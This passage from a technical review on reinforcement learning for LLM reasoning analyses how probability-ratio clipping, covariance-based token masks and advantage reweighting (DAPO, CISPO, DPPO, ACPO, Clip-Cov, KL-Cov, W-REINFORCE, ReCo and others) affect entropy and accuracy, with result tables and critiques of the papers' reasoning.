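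$$r \approx 1 + (1-p)\,\Delta z_a - \sum_{v\neq a}\pi_v\,\Delta z_v, \qquad \text{Var}(r) \approx \sigma^2(1-p)^2(1+S)$$

$S$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lowest when the other candidates are equally likely. The variance is therefore roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so the ratio's standard deviation is about ten times as large for a token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.90.

In a sample of 54,173 tokens, the measured variance was close to $0.005\,(1-p)^{1.90}$. This gives standard deviations of 0.070 and 0.008 for the two tokens, so a limit 0.2 away from 1 is about three standard deviations away for the unlikely token and 25 for the likely one. If the drift came mainly from each token's own update, the variance would follow the fourth power of $1-p$, so an exponent near 2 suggests that most of the drift comes from other tokens in the batch.

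*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern: ratios were close to 1 for tokens the model had been certain of and varied widely for unlikely tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports that, at sixteen updates per batch, *DAPO* clipped 35% to 50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4, but only 5% to 15% of those above 0.8. The upper limit on the ratio in these runs was 1.3, which no token starting above 0.8 can reach, so clips in that group must come from the lower limit.

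With one update per batch, clipping does nothing, because every ratio is still 1. It also does little with a few updates. When Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, clipping dropped only four tokens in every 10,000. However, ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update if the trainer takes the original probabilities from the software that generated the answers, because that software and the training software can compute different probabilities from identical parameters. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured these ratios for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and found that they varied most for unlikely tokens.

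### The two limits push entropy in opposite directions

*DAPO* found that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Its clip-higher method raises that limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A token at 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 within one batch instead of 0.012, so the token at 0.013 would still exceed the limit. The difference compounds over batches because each new batch resets the ratio. If a token reached exactly the limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

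Policy entropy stayed higher with clip-higher, and adding it to a recipe that already ignored cut-off answers raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports that clip-higher helped retain entropy. *DAPO* left the lower limit at 0.8, on the grounds that loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed both limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, and their result follows from the four cases. The upper limit lowers entropy because it mostly removes rewards on unlikely tokens, which would have raised it. The lower limit raises entropy because it mostly removes penalties on unlikely tokens, which would have lowered it.

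They trained models with random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. Random rewards make the advantage independent of the token, so without clipping the effects on entropy cancel on average. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. One reason may be that the upper limit is closer to 1 on a logarithmic scale, at a distance of 0.18 against 0.22 for the lower limit. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 increases its distance to 0.25.

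The proof applies only where one token is far more likely than the rest. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token's probability must be at least about 0.987. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems, 63% of positions had a token with probability above 0.99 at the start, and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but leaves out the uncertain ones, where the choice of token could matter most. It also covers only a single step from one sampled token, which must be the most likely one.

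Park and colleagues avoided these restrictions with a direct test. They copied a model and its optimiser after the first update on a batch, then made the second update with no limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006 nats.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one limit removed at a time. The scores are averages over four maths tests and three training runs, in per cent, with standard deviations between runs:

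| Limits | pass@32 | avg@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit increased the share of problems that at least one of 32 samples solved (pass@32), but hardly changed average accuracy. In 15 other combinations of limits on the 3B model, higher entropy again went with higher pass@32 and had no clear relation to average accuracy.

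Entropy can also fall for reasons other than clipping. With no upper clipping limit, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones. This fits the earlier account that entropy falls because likely tokens tend to have higher advantages.

### Limiting the ratio without dropping the token

The ratio also acts as a weight on tokens that clipping keeps. If two rewarded tokens both start at a probability of 0.50, and one falls to 0.30 while the other rises to 0.59, their weights are 0.60 and 1.18. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that this gives too little weight to rewarded tokens whose probability has fallen and too much to those whose probability has risen.

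*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with CISPO, an algorithm that keeps the ratio as a weight but never drops a token. MiniMax, the company that built the model, found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in its base model. Rewarding them once raised their ratios so far that clipping removed them from later updates on the same batch. MiniMax made sixteen updates per batch and found clip-higher less effective in that setting.

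In the sum over tokens, CISPO sets the clipping factor $c$ to 1 for every token and replaces the ratio with

$$\hat r = \min(r,\; 1+\varepsilon)$$

The trainer treats $\hat r$ as a fixed number, so the gradient still flows through the token's log-probability. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.45. If a rewarded token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, its ratio is 2, so GRPO drops the token, while CISPO keeps it with weight 1.45. If a penalised token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005, GRPO drops the token, while CISPO keeps it with weight 0.5. CISPO's penalties therefore weaken as a token becomes less likely, but its rewards still apply at the capped weight.

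On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched *DAPO*'s AIME 2024 score in half the training steps. MiniMax kept using CISPO for later models (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026).

Qi and colleagues object that CISPO keeps applying the gradient however far the model has drifted. They also regard clip-higher as a patch, because it still measures drift by the ratio of one sampled token. Their example is a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside the usual limit, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens.

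Their method, DPPO, limits the change in the distribution instead. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO, in its simplest form, drops a token when the token's probability has moved more than a fixed amount in the rewarded direction. With a threshold of 0.02, DPPO would keep the token that rose from 0.01 to 0.013 and drop the one that rose from 0.90 to 0.93, whereas ordinary clipping would do the reverse. Qi and colleagues report faster and more stable training than with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO still applies the same threshold at every position in an answer.

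### Two opposite rules and one proposed explanation

The 80/20 mask trains only on the most uncertain positions, while Advantage Reweighting and Lopti reduce the influence of unlikely tokens. Unlikely tokens occur mostly at uncertain positions, so the mask concentrates training on many of the same tokens whose influence the other two methods reduce. Yet Wang and colleagues reported gains from the mask, as did Yang and colleagues from the other two methods.

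*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the conflict to the number of updates per batch, which was sixteen for Wang and colleagues and two for Yang and colleagues. With two updates, clipping removes few tokens, so the large, noisy gradients of unlikely tokens dominate and damping them helps. With sixteen, clipping removes many of the unlikely tokens and likely tokens dominate, so damping the remaining unlikely ones discards useful signal. Clipped tokens were also concentrated where both probability and entropy were low. On this account, the 80/20 mask works because it selects high-entropy positions, where tokens are more likely to survive clipping.

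The paper supports this explanation, which it calls a gradient dominance reversal, with a formula for the average push on a sampled token's logit:

$$G = (1-p)\; r\; A\; c$$

To average $G$ over tokens with the same probability, it makes three assumptions:

- The ratio follows a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and the spread derived above.
- The advantage rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio, with a slope $\mu$ that may depend on $p$.
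- The advantage has no other source of variation.

Together, the last two assumptions mean that the sign of a token's advantage matches the direction its ratio has moved. This is a strong simplification, because Yang and colleagues found that likely tokens often did not become more likely after being rewarded.

When the drift is small, the average of $G$ is proportional to $\mu(1-p)^3$, so with the same slope, a token with probability 0.1 has an average 729 times that of a token with probability 0.9. As drift grows, clipping removes more of the unlikely tokens' contribution. The paper reports that likely tokens eventually have the larger average in a numerical evaluation with a constant slope, and that this also holds if the ratio follows a normal distribution.

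The normal version does not support this. Let $s$ be the size of the drift, so that the ratio's standard deviation is $s(1-p)$, and let both limits lie $\varepsilon$ away from 1. The average then simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,p] = \frac{\mu}{s}\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x^2\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x}{s(1-p)}\right)dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For any amount of drift, this is larger for less likely tokens. Clipping narrows the gap but cannot reverse it. The log-normal formula behaves similarly. With $s = 1$, which is already extreme drift, and limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with probability 0.1 still has an average more than 100 times that of a token with probability 0.9. A reversal would need a slope that is much steeper for likely tokens, and the paper gives no evidence of one.

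In the paper's measurements of Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training, unlikely tokens had much larger gradients than likely ones when the drift was small, but smaller gradients when the drift was greater. The reversal may therefore be real, even though the paper's formula does not explain it.

### The rules tested at two and sixteen updates

The same paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with each rule, using both two and sixteen updates per batch. AR-Lopti combines Advantage Reweighting with Lopti, and ACPO is the paper's own method. The scores are average accuracies over six tests, in per cent:

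| Method | Two updates | Sixteen updates |
|---|---|---|
| AR-Lopti | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Bottom 80% by entropy | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| *DAPO* | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| CISPO | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| ACPO | 39.9 | 38.7 |

The results fit the explanation in one respect. With more updates per batch, AR-Lopti's score fell by seven points, while the entropy mask's score barely fell. The choice between uncertain and confident positions made no difference at two updates per batch, but made a five-point difference at sixteen.

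But neither rule beat *DAPO* in either setting. AR-Lopti trailed it by five points even at two updates, where damping should help if the explanation is right. AR-Lopti may have been at a disadvantage because the paper used a reweighting strength that suited Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles, not the lower one they had found best for mathematics.

The two settings differ in batch size as well as in how off-policy they are. Each update used 64 questions in the two-update runs and 16 in the sixteen-update runs, with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. The sixteen-update runs therefore made four times as many updates, each from a noisier gradient. Some of AR-Lopti's loss could come from these differences rather than from clipping.

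The number of updates per batch seems to affect which rule works, but the task matters as well. On questions about tables, the 7B model at sixteen updates scored 66.6% with AR-Lopti, 65.8% with *DAPO*, and 61.8% with the entropy mask. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a 3B model trained at sixteen updates scored 74.0% with the bottom 80% of positions and 73.8% with the top 20%.

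CISPO was the least predictable method. On Countdown it scored 74.3% at two updates, slightly above DAPO, but only 55.1% at sixteen. MiniMax had developed it for sixteen updates, so the number of updates alone cannot explain the low score.

### Limits that depend on probability

ACPO, short for Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization, gives unlikely tokens wider limits. It sorts tokens into five equal bands by their original probability, measures the standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of the ratios in each band, and clips at a distance of

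$$\varepsilon_b = 0.2 + 3\sigma_b$$

from 1. At the variance measured above, the limits would be about 0.61 and 1.39 in the middle of the lowest band, and 0.78 and 1.22 in the middle of the highest. The token that rose from 0.01 to 0.013 would stay in the update. In the sixteen-update maths runs, ACPO clipped fewer than 20% of tokens in every band. Since it widens the lower limit as well as the upper one, and the two have opposite effects on entropy, the rule does not determine whether entropy rises.

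ACPO had the best average in both columns of the table, though *DAPO* beat it on AIME 2024 by about three points with two updates and about two points with sixteen. The paper reports that most of ACPO's gains are statistically significant. But the sample sizes in those tests equal the number of answers generated per question, so the tests appear to measure variation between answers from one trained model, not variation between training runs.

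Much of the benefit may come simply from a wider upper limit. On Countdown, the paper fixed *DAPO*'s upper limit at the largest value that ACPO had used:

| Method | Two updates | Sixteen updates |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| *DAPO* with the wider upper limit | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| ACPO | 75.7 | 76.3 |

At sixteen updates, the fixed limit gave about four-fifths of ACPO's gain.

*BandPO* (2026) derives its limits from a cap on how far the whole distribution may move. If total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is capped at $\delta$, the upper limit on the ratio for a token with probability $p$ is $1 + \delta/p$. With $\delta = 0.02$, a probability of 0.01 may triple, while a probability of 0.90 may rise by only 2.2%. ACPO's limits differ far less between likely and unlikely tokens, and they widen as the ratios spread out.

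*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* also argues that clipping changes the direction of learning. It compared the usual clipped gradient with an on-policy gradient that used all the samples in a single step. The two gradients were nearly equal in length, but their directions differed by an average of 47.4 degrees. To get this average, the paper measured the angles between the two gradients' sets of 128 strongest input directions in each layer.

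The 47-degree angle is hard to attribute to clipping alone, because the two gradients also differ in how far the model has drifted and how the samples are grouped. Some of the angle could be noise, since the paper gives no angle for two ordinary gradients from different samples. The measure also ignores sign, so a gradient and its opposite would be zero degrees apart. Length shows the effect of clipping more clearly. Removing clipping made the gradient about 200 times as long and turned it 50.7 degrees from the clipped one, while CISPO's gradient was 33 times as long.

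### When the damage comes after the suspicious token

Tian and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch to 1,024. With the usual limits, clipping dropped more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned quickly at first, but training later collapsed. Before each collapse, the average ratio of penalised tokens fell sharply, meaning the model had become much less likely to write its earlier wrong answers.

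They treated a penalised token as a warning sign if its ratio fell below 0.0001, and tested which tokens they had to mask to prevent the collapse:

| Masked in wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the warning tokens | Collapse |
| Only the other tokens after the first warning | Stable |
| All tokens after the first warning | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

The warning tokens were already almost harmless, because a ratio below 0.0001 leaves almost nothing to mask. The tokens that follow can have ratios near 1 and keep nearly their full weight, even though the model has become very unlikely to reach that point in the text. The probability of reaching token $t$ has changed by the product of all earlier ratios:

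$$R_{t-1} = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} r_j$$

If one earlier ratio is 0.0001 and the others are near 1, the model is about 10,000 times less likely to reach this context than when it wrote the answer. Token-level clipping doesn't account for this change because it depends only on $r_t$.

Mu-GRPO uses the wide limits and masks a whole wrong answer once a warning token appears. Over full training runs, it masked between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. With 1,024 updates per batch, it beat standard GRPO with four updates on four of five models, sometimes only slightly. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy was 48.2%, against 50.3% for standard GRPO. Mu-GRPO also trained about 1.5 times as fast on average.

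Mu-GRPO still needed an upper limit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, limits of 3, 5 and 10 gave average accuracies between 47.3% and 48.0%, but removing the limit reduced accuracy to 43.6%. Raising the warning threshold from 0.0001 to 0.1 masked useful answers too early and lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 45.2%.

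## Masks and weights that combine probability with reward

Clipping depends on how far a token's probability ratio has moved from 1, so it has no effect on the first update on a batch. Other rules use the token's probability and its answer's advantage, so they can act from the first update. They can target one of the four combinations of high or low probability and positive or negative advantage, such as unlikely tokens in penalised answers, where the penalty lowers entropy.

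### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues turn the covariance formula for entropy change into a score for each sampled token:

$$s_i = \big(\ln p_i - \overline{\ln p}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

The bars mark averages over all tokens in the batch. Clip-Cov masks 0.02% of the batch (two tokens in 10,000), chosen at random from the tokens with scores between 1 and 5. KL-Cov instead takes the tokens with the highest scores, 0.2% of the batch for a 7B model and 0.02% for a 32B model, and adds a penalty that keeps their probabilities near the old values.

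Almost all the tokens that the score selects come from one of the four cases, unlikely tokens in answers with negative advantage. Suppose the average advantage is zero and the average log-probability is −0.37, which matches the entropy of 0.37 that *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* measured in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. A token with probability 0.99 in an answer with advantage +1 scores only 0.36, because its log-probability cannot rise above zero. A token with probability 0.01 in an answer with advantage −1 scores 4.24. With eight answers per question, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so no rewarded token could score above 0.98, just below Clip-Cov's band. Clip-Cov therefore mostly spares unlikely tokens from punishment. In the earlier ten-sample batch, masking those tokens was enough to stop entropy from falling.

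This makes Clip-Cov a counterpart to clip-higher, which lets through more rewards on unlikely tokens. Cui and colleagues found that the tokens that clip-higher adds have an average score of about −0.03.

Clip-Cov leaves most eligible tokens unmasked. At the first training step, the tokens between the top 0.2% and the top 2% had an average score of about 1.19, so the eligible range contains many times more tokens than the method masks. Clip-Cov never masks tokens with scores above 5, whereas KL-Cov selects those tokens first.

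KL-Cov works as a soft mask. The published pseudo-code computes its penalty as the absolute change in the sampled token's log-probability, with a coefficient of 1. Suppose a selected token has advantage −1.2 and its ratio has fallen to 0.9. The advantage term pushes the token's log-probability down with a strength of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the KL-Cov penalty pushes it back up with a strength of 1, so the token's probability almost stops changing. The pseudo-code also omits ordinary clipping for all tokens, whereas Clip-Cov keeps it. This omission may explain part of KL-Cov's effect on entropy. When *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* removed clipping from GRPO and changed nothing else, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.067.

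Cui and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, with eight answers per question and eight updates per batch. The averages cover seven tests, in per cent:

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

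KL-Cov gained 2.0 points over GRPO on the 7B model and 6.4 on the 32B model. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused potential from pretraining. But the 32B GRPO baseline was also weak. It scored 21.8% on AIME 2024, hardly more than the 7B model's 21.2%, and clip-higher alone achieved most of KL-Cov's gain on that test. The covariance methods' lead of three to five points over clip-higher in the 32B average is better evidence for them than their gain over GRPO.

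When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Masking more tokens or raising the penalty coefficient increased entropy further. Cui and colleagues saw no relation between the entropy level they set and the model's accuracy, and they leave open whether a best level exists.

### A random mask as a control

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests whether the score is needed at all. Its control, Rand-Pos-Clip, masks the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but draws them at random from rewarded answers. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch under many rules. Accuracy is the average over five maths tests, in per cent:

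| Method | avg@64 | pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 0.018 |
| Clip-higher | 44.0 | 73.8 | 0.539 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0 | 75.8 | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 74.4 | 0.197 |
| Rand-Pos-Clip | 44.9 | 73.1 | 0.058 |
| Rewarded tokens only | 42.3 | 67.7 | 0.015 |
| Penalised tokens only | 42.7 | 73.5 | 0.884 |
| Reweighting, in two stages | 44.9 | 72.0 | 0.330 |
| Reweighting, by epoch | 45.1 | 72.1 | 0.052 |
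| Reweighting, guided by entropy | 45.7 | 73.2 | 0.187 |

The score matters for entropy, since Clip-Cov ended with more than three times the entropy of the random mask while masking no more tokens. This fits the estimate that the top 0.02% of scores account for about two-fifths of the net covariance. Neither the score nor masking itself made a difference to average accuracy, since plain GRPO did just as well as both masks. Clip-Cov's lead of 2.7 points in pass@64 is weak evidence of a benefit, because 2.0 of those points come from three AIME questions.

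The random mask is also an imperfect control because it masks tokens in rewarded answers, while Clip-Cov mostly masks tokens in penalised ones. The two therefore differ in the sign of the advantage as well as in how they select tokens. A stricter control would mask random tokens, or random unlikely tokens, in wrong answers.

The control's rise from 0.018 to 0.058 may be variation between runs. If Clip-Cov masked its usual share of tokens, the random mask removed about two ordinary tokens in 10,000, which should barely change entropy according to the entropy formula. The paper interprets the rise as evidence that weights on rewarded tokens control entropy, but its other experiments support that claim much more strongly.

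The same paper also tested the covariance formula more strictly. Cui and colleagues had compared the curves of covariance and entropy change and found them similar. This paper computed rank correlations between the two and found them weak across five kinds of training run. It suggests the optimiser may be the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but trainers use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients.

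### Turning down the rewards

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* proposes Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies every rewarded token's contribution by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and leaves penalised tokens unchanged. In the two-stage version, $\lambda$ is 0 for the first half of training, then rises steadily to 1. Another version raises $\lambda$ in equal steps from 0 in the first epoch to 1 in the last. The entropy-guided version lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 otherwise.

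The paper justifies this with the frequency argument, which cannot fully explain entropy collapse. Even so, the guided version of the method held entropy near its target and had the highest average accuracy in the table, though only 0.7 points above GRPO. The additive entropy term from *Reasoning with Exploration* reached 45.5% in the same set-up with a final entropy of 0.017, so the small gain did not require high entropy.

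The guided version did worse than GRPO on the programming test LiveCodeBench, scoring 6.9% against 12.4%, although it followed instructions slightly better. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four updates per batch, it averaged 21.6% on the maths tests and GRPO averaged 21.4%. GRPO with one update per batch averaged 26.0%, so on that model the number of updates affected the score far more than the reweighting did.

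### Training on right answers only, or on wrong answers only

At its extremes, such a weight leaves out either right or wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested both extremes by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems. Entropy on held-out questions dropped rapidly when the model trained only on right answers, but stayed close to the untrained model's when it trained only on wrong ones. GRPO's entropy was in between. The table above shows the same contrast, with a final entropy of 0.015 for right answers only and 0.884 for wrong answers only.

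| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only with penalties, and no rewards, came within a point of GRPO on a single attempt and solved more problems than GRPO in 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how penalties redistribute probability. A penalty lowers the probability of the sampled token and raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts towards alternatives that were already likely. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. This explanation fits likely tokens better than unlikely ones, because penalising an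 unlikely token mostly strengthens the most likely token.

It is also surprising that training only on right answers differs so much from training only on wrong ones. The first method scores right answers +1 and wrong answers 0, while the second scores them 0 and −1, so every score differs by 1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the expected first update on a batch. With enough samples, and ignoring any division by answer length, both methods would therefore begin with the same update.

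The difference must come from what this average leaves out. The constant does not cancel exactly within a real batch, and later updates on the same batch differ too. In those updates, a rewarded token that has become more likely gets a larger ratio and counts for more, until clipping stops it, while a penalised token that has become less likely counts for less. Zhu and colleagues made four updates per batch, so the effect of rewards could compound from one update to the next while that of penalties shrank.

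W-REINFORCE, their compromise, keeps penalties at full strength and multiplies rewards by 0.1. Right answers then score +0.1 and wrong ones −1, or −0.45 ± 0.55. On average, this is ordinary REINFORCE (the basic algorithm without group statistics) with a 45% smaller step and a constant push away from whatever the model sampled. W-REINFORCE had the best or nearly the best result at most values of $k$, but it beat training on wrong answers alone by only one question in pass@256 on AIME 2025. The main comparison also has no run with a reward factor of 1, so it does not isolate the benefit of reducing rewards.

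How well penalties work alone depends on what the model already knows. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with that mode on, while training on right answers brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, and penalties were enough to bring it out. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on only right answers and training on only wrong answers were about equally effective where the model suited the task, and that either recovered most of the gain from full training. On logic tasks that the model was poor at, training on only right answers worked consistently better. This makes sense if penalties mainly shift a model toward other answers it might give, which helps only if some of those are good.

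*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirmed the effects on entropy but found that training on only right or only wrong answers damaged reasoning, increasingly so as training went on. Right-only training also shortened answers, while wrong-only training lengthened them. Wrong-only training matched *DAPO* in pass@32 on only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which belongs to the family Zhu and colleagues had used.

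### Paying more for unusual right answers

W-REINFORCE reduces all rewards equally, whereas *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reduces them most for answers the model was already likely to give. The paper studies formal theorem proving, where a computer checks every proof. GRPO training made the model more likely to produce correct proofs that were already among its likeliest, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. On held-out theorems, the trained model did better than the model before GRPO training when each was allowed up to 16 attempts, but worse when each was allowed hundreds.

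Their unlikeliness reward ranks the $G$ answers to a question from the most likely, with rank 0, to the least likely. A right answer then receives

$$1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}}{G}$$

and a wrong one receives zero. Suppose four answers include three right ones, at ranks 0, 1 and 3. Their rewards are 0.75, 0.81 and 0.94, and after GRPO's normalisation their advantages are +0.34, +0.51 and +0.85. Without the change, each would have had +0.58.

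All tokens in an answer share the altered advantage, so the method boosts the ordinary words in a rare proof as much as the unusual step that made it rare. It can also penalise a correct answer, although He, Fried and Welleck state that correctness still sets the direction of each update. They skip groups in which every answer gets the same mark, but the problem can occur in groups that are almost entirely right. In a group of 32 with 31 right answers, the average reward is about 0.84 and the likeliest right proof receives 0.75, so GRPO's normalisation gives that proof an advantage of roughly −0.6 and training makes it less likely. This starts to happen when about seven-eighths of a group is right.

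Over one pass through 9,600 theorems, the starting model proved 7,707 with 32 attempts at each, GRPO proved 7,860, and adding the unlikeliness reward raised the count to 8,023. Training twice on each batch without the new reward gave 8,008, and combining the two changes gave 8,065. The altered runs also penalized distance from the starting model five times as strongly as the GRPO run did, but He, Fried and Welleck report that the stronger penalty alone did not much improve results at many attempts. They suggest that the second round of training on each batch helps because likely proofs reach the clipping limit early and leave the later updates to rare ones. For single tokens, clipping works the other way and stops unlikely tokens first, so this explanation needs a direct test.

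### A Gaussian weight on the covariance score

In 2026 three groups refined these ideas in different directions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Extreme Tokens*, keep the score of Cui and colleagues but replace the mask with a smooth weight:

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{s_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the batch, so there is no threshold to tune. A token whose score is one standard deviation from zero keeps 61% of its weight, a token at two keeps 14%, and a token at three keeps about 1%. The method then rescales the weights to average one.

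Because the score is squared, the weight damps extreme scores of either sign. Large negative scores belong to unlikely tokens in rewarded answers. Updates on these tokens raise entropy, and clip-higher is designed to let them through. Because the weight damps these updates too, the method should stabilize entropy more than raise it. Only unlikely tokens reach extreme scores, so the method comes close to damping unlikely tokens in general. The effect is similar to the Advantage Reweighting of Yang and colleagues, but sharper, and stronger where the advantage is large.

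The results fit this. In their GRPO run on a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason at length, entropy swung down and then up, and accuracy on the 500 questions of MATH-500 fell from 85.0% at step 100 to 79.8% at step 200. With the Gaussian weight, accuracy went from 87.0% to 86.4% over the same steps. Averaged over five tests, the method scored 55.3%, against 53.6% for Clip-Cov and 52.6% for GRPO. On a 7B model, the method averaged 46.7%, Clip-Cov 44.7% and GRPO 44.1%. The steadier accuracy on MATH-500 is more convincing than these averages, which a few questions can shift. On the smaller model, four questions from the 40-question AMC test account for 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained over GRPO.

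### ReCo and the room left for alternatives

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, object to the importance ratio itself, because it gives a token more weight as the token becomes likelier. They replace it with

$$r^{\text{var}} = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{p_{\text{old}}\,(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at a probability of 0.5 and small for tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. Park, Hwang and colleagues describe the rule as giving more weight to open decisions. But the formula divides by the old value of the same product, so at the first update on a batch every token has a weight of 1, whether the decision was open or settled. The rule responds only to movement within a batch:

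| Probability | Ordinary ratio | ReCo's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.013 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 → 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.42 |

The rule hardly affects unlikely tokens. For a likely token, a reward shrinks quickly as the token's probability approaches 1, and a penalty grows as the probability falls. Both changes raise entropy. The rule also loosens clipping. With the usual lower clipping limit, a penalty on a token that started at 0.90 stops when the probability reaches 0.72, but under ReCo's ratio it continues until about 0.08.

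A second weight applies to whole answers and in effect mildly favors less predictable ones. It divides each answer's contribution by $G$, the number of answers in the group, times the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. With eight answers per group, the weight is 0.14 when the mean is 0.9 and 0.18 when it is 0.7. The rationale is that likely answers appear repeatedly in a group and so count several times, but long answers almost never repeat exactly. For example, a given 500-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.9 has a joint probability of about one in $10^{23}$.

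ReCo did well in the measure it was designed for. Average pass@64 over five maths tests was:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

For small numbers of attempts, ReCo was about level with GRPO. On the 1.5B model, the token ratio alone gave 67.7% and the answer weight alone gave 68.1%, so each accounted for a good part of the gain. Inverting the ordinary ratio, as *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* proposes, gave only 66.0%. Late in the training of the 7B model, 95% of the answers in a group of 16 still opened differently under ReCo, compared with 66% under GRPO. On Llama, most of ReCo's gain came from undoing damage caused by training, since the untrained model still did better.

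### Separate settings for successes and failures

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, argue that some entropy should go. Their method, AsymGRPO, uses no token probabilities. It depends on the share $g$ of answers in the group that are right:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \left(\frac{1-g}{g}\right)^{\beta_+}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{g}{1-g}\right)^{\beta_-}$$

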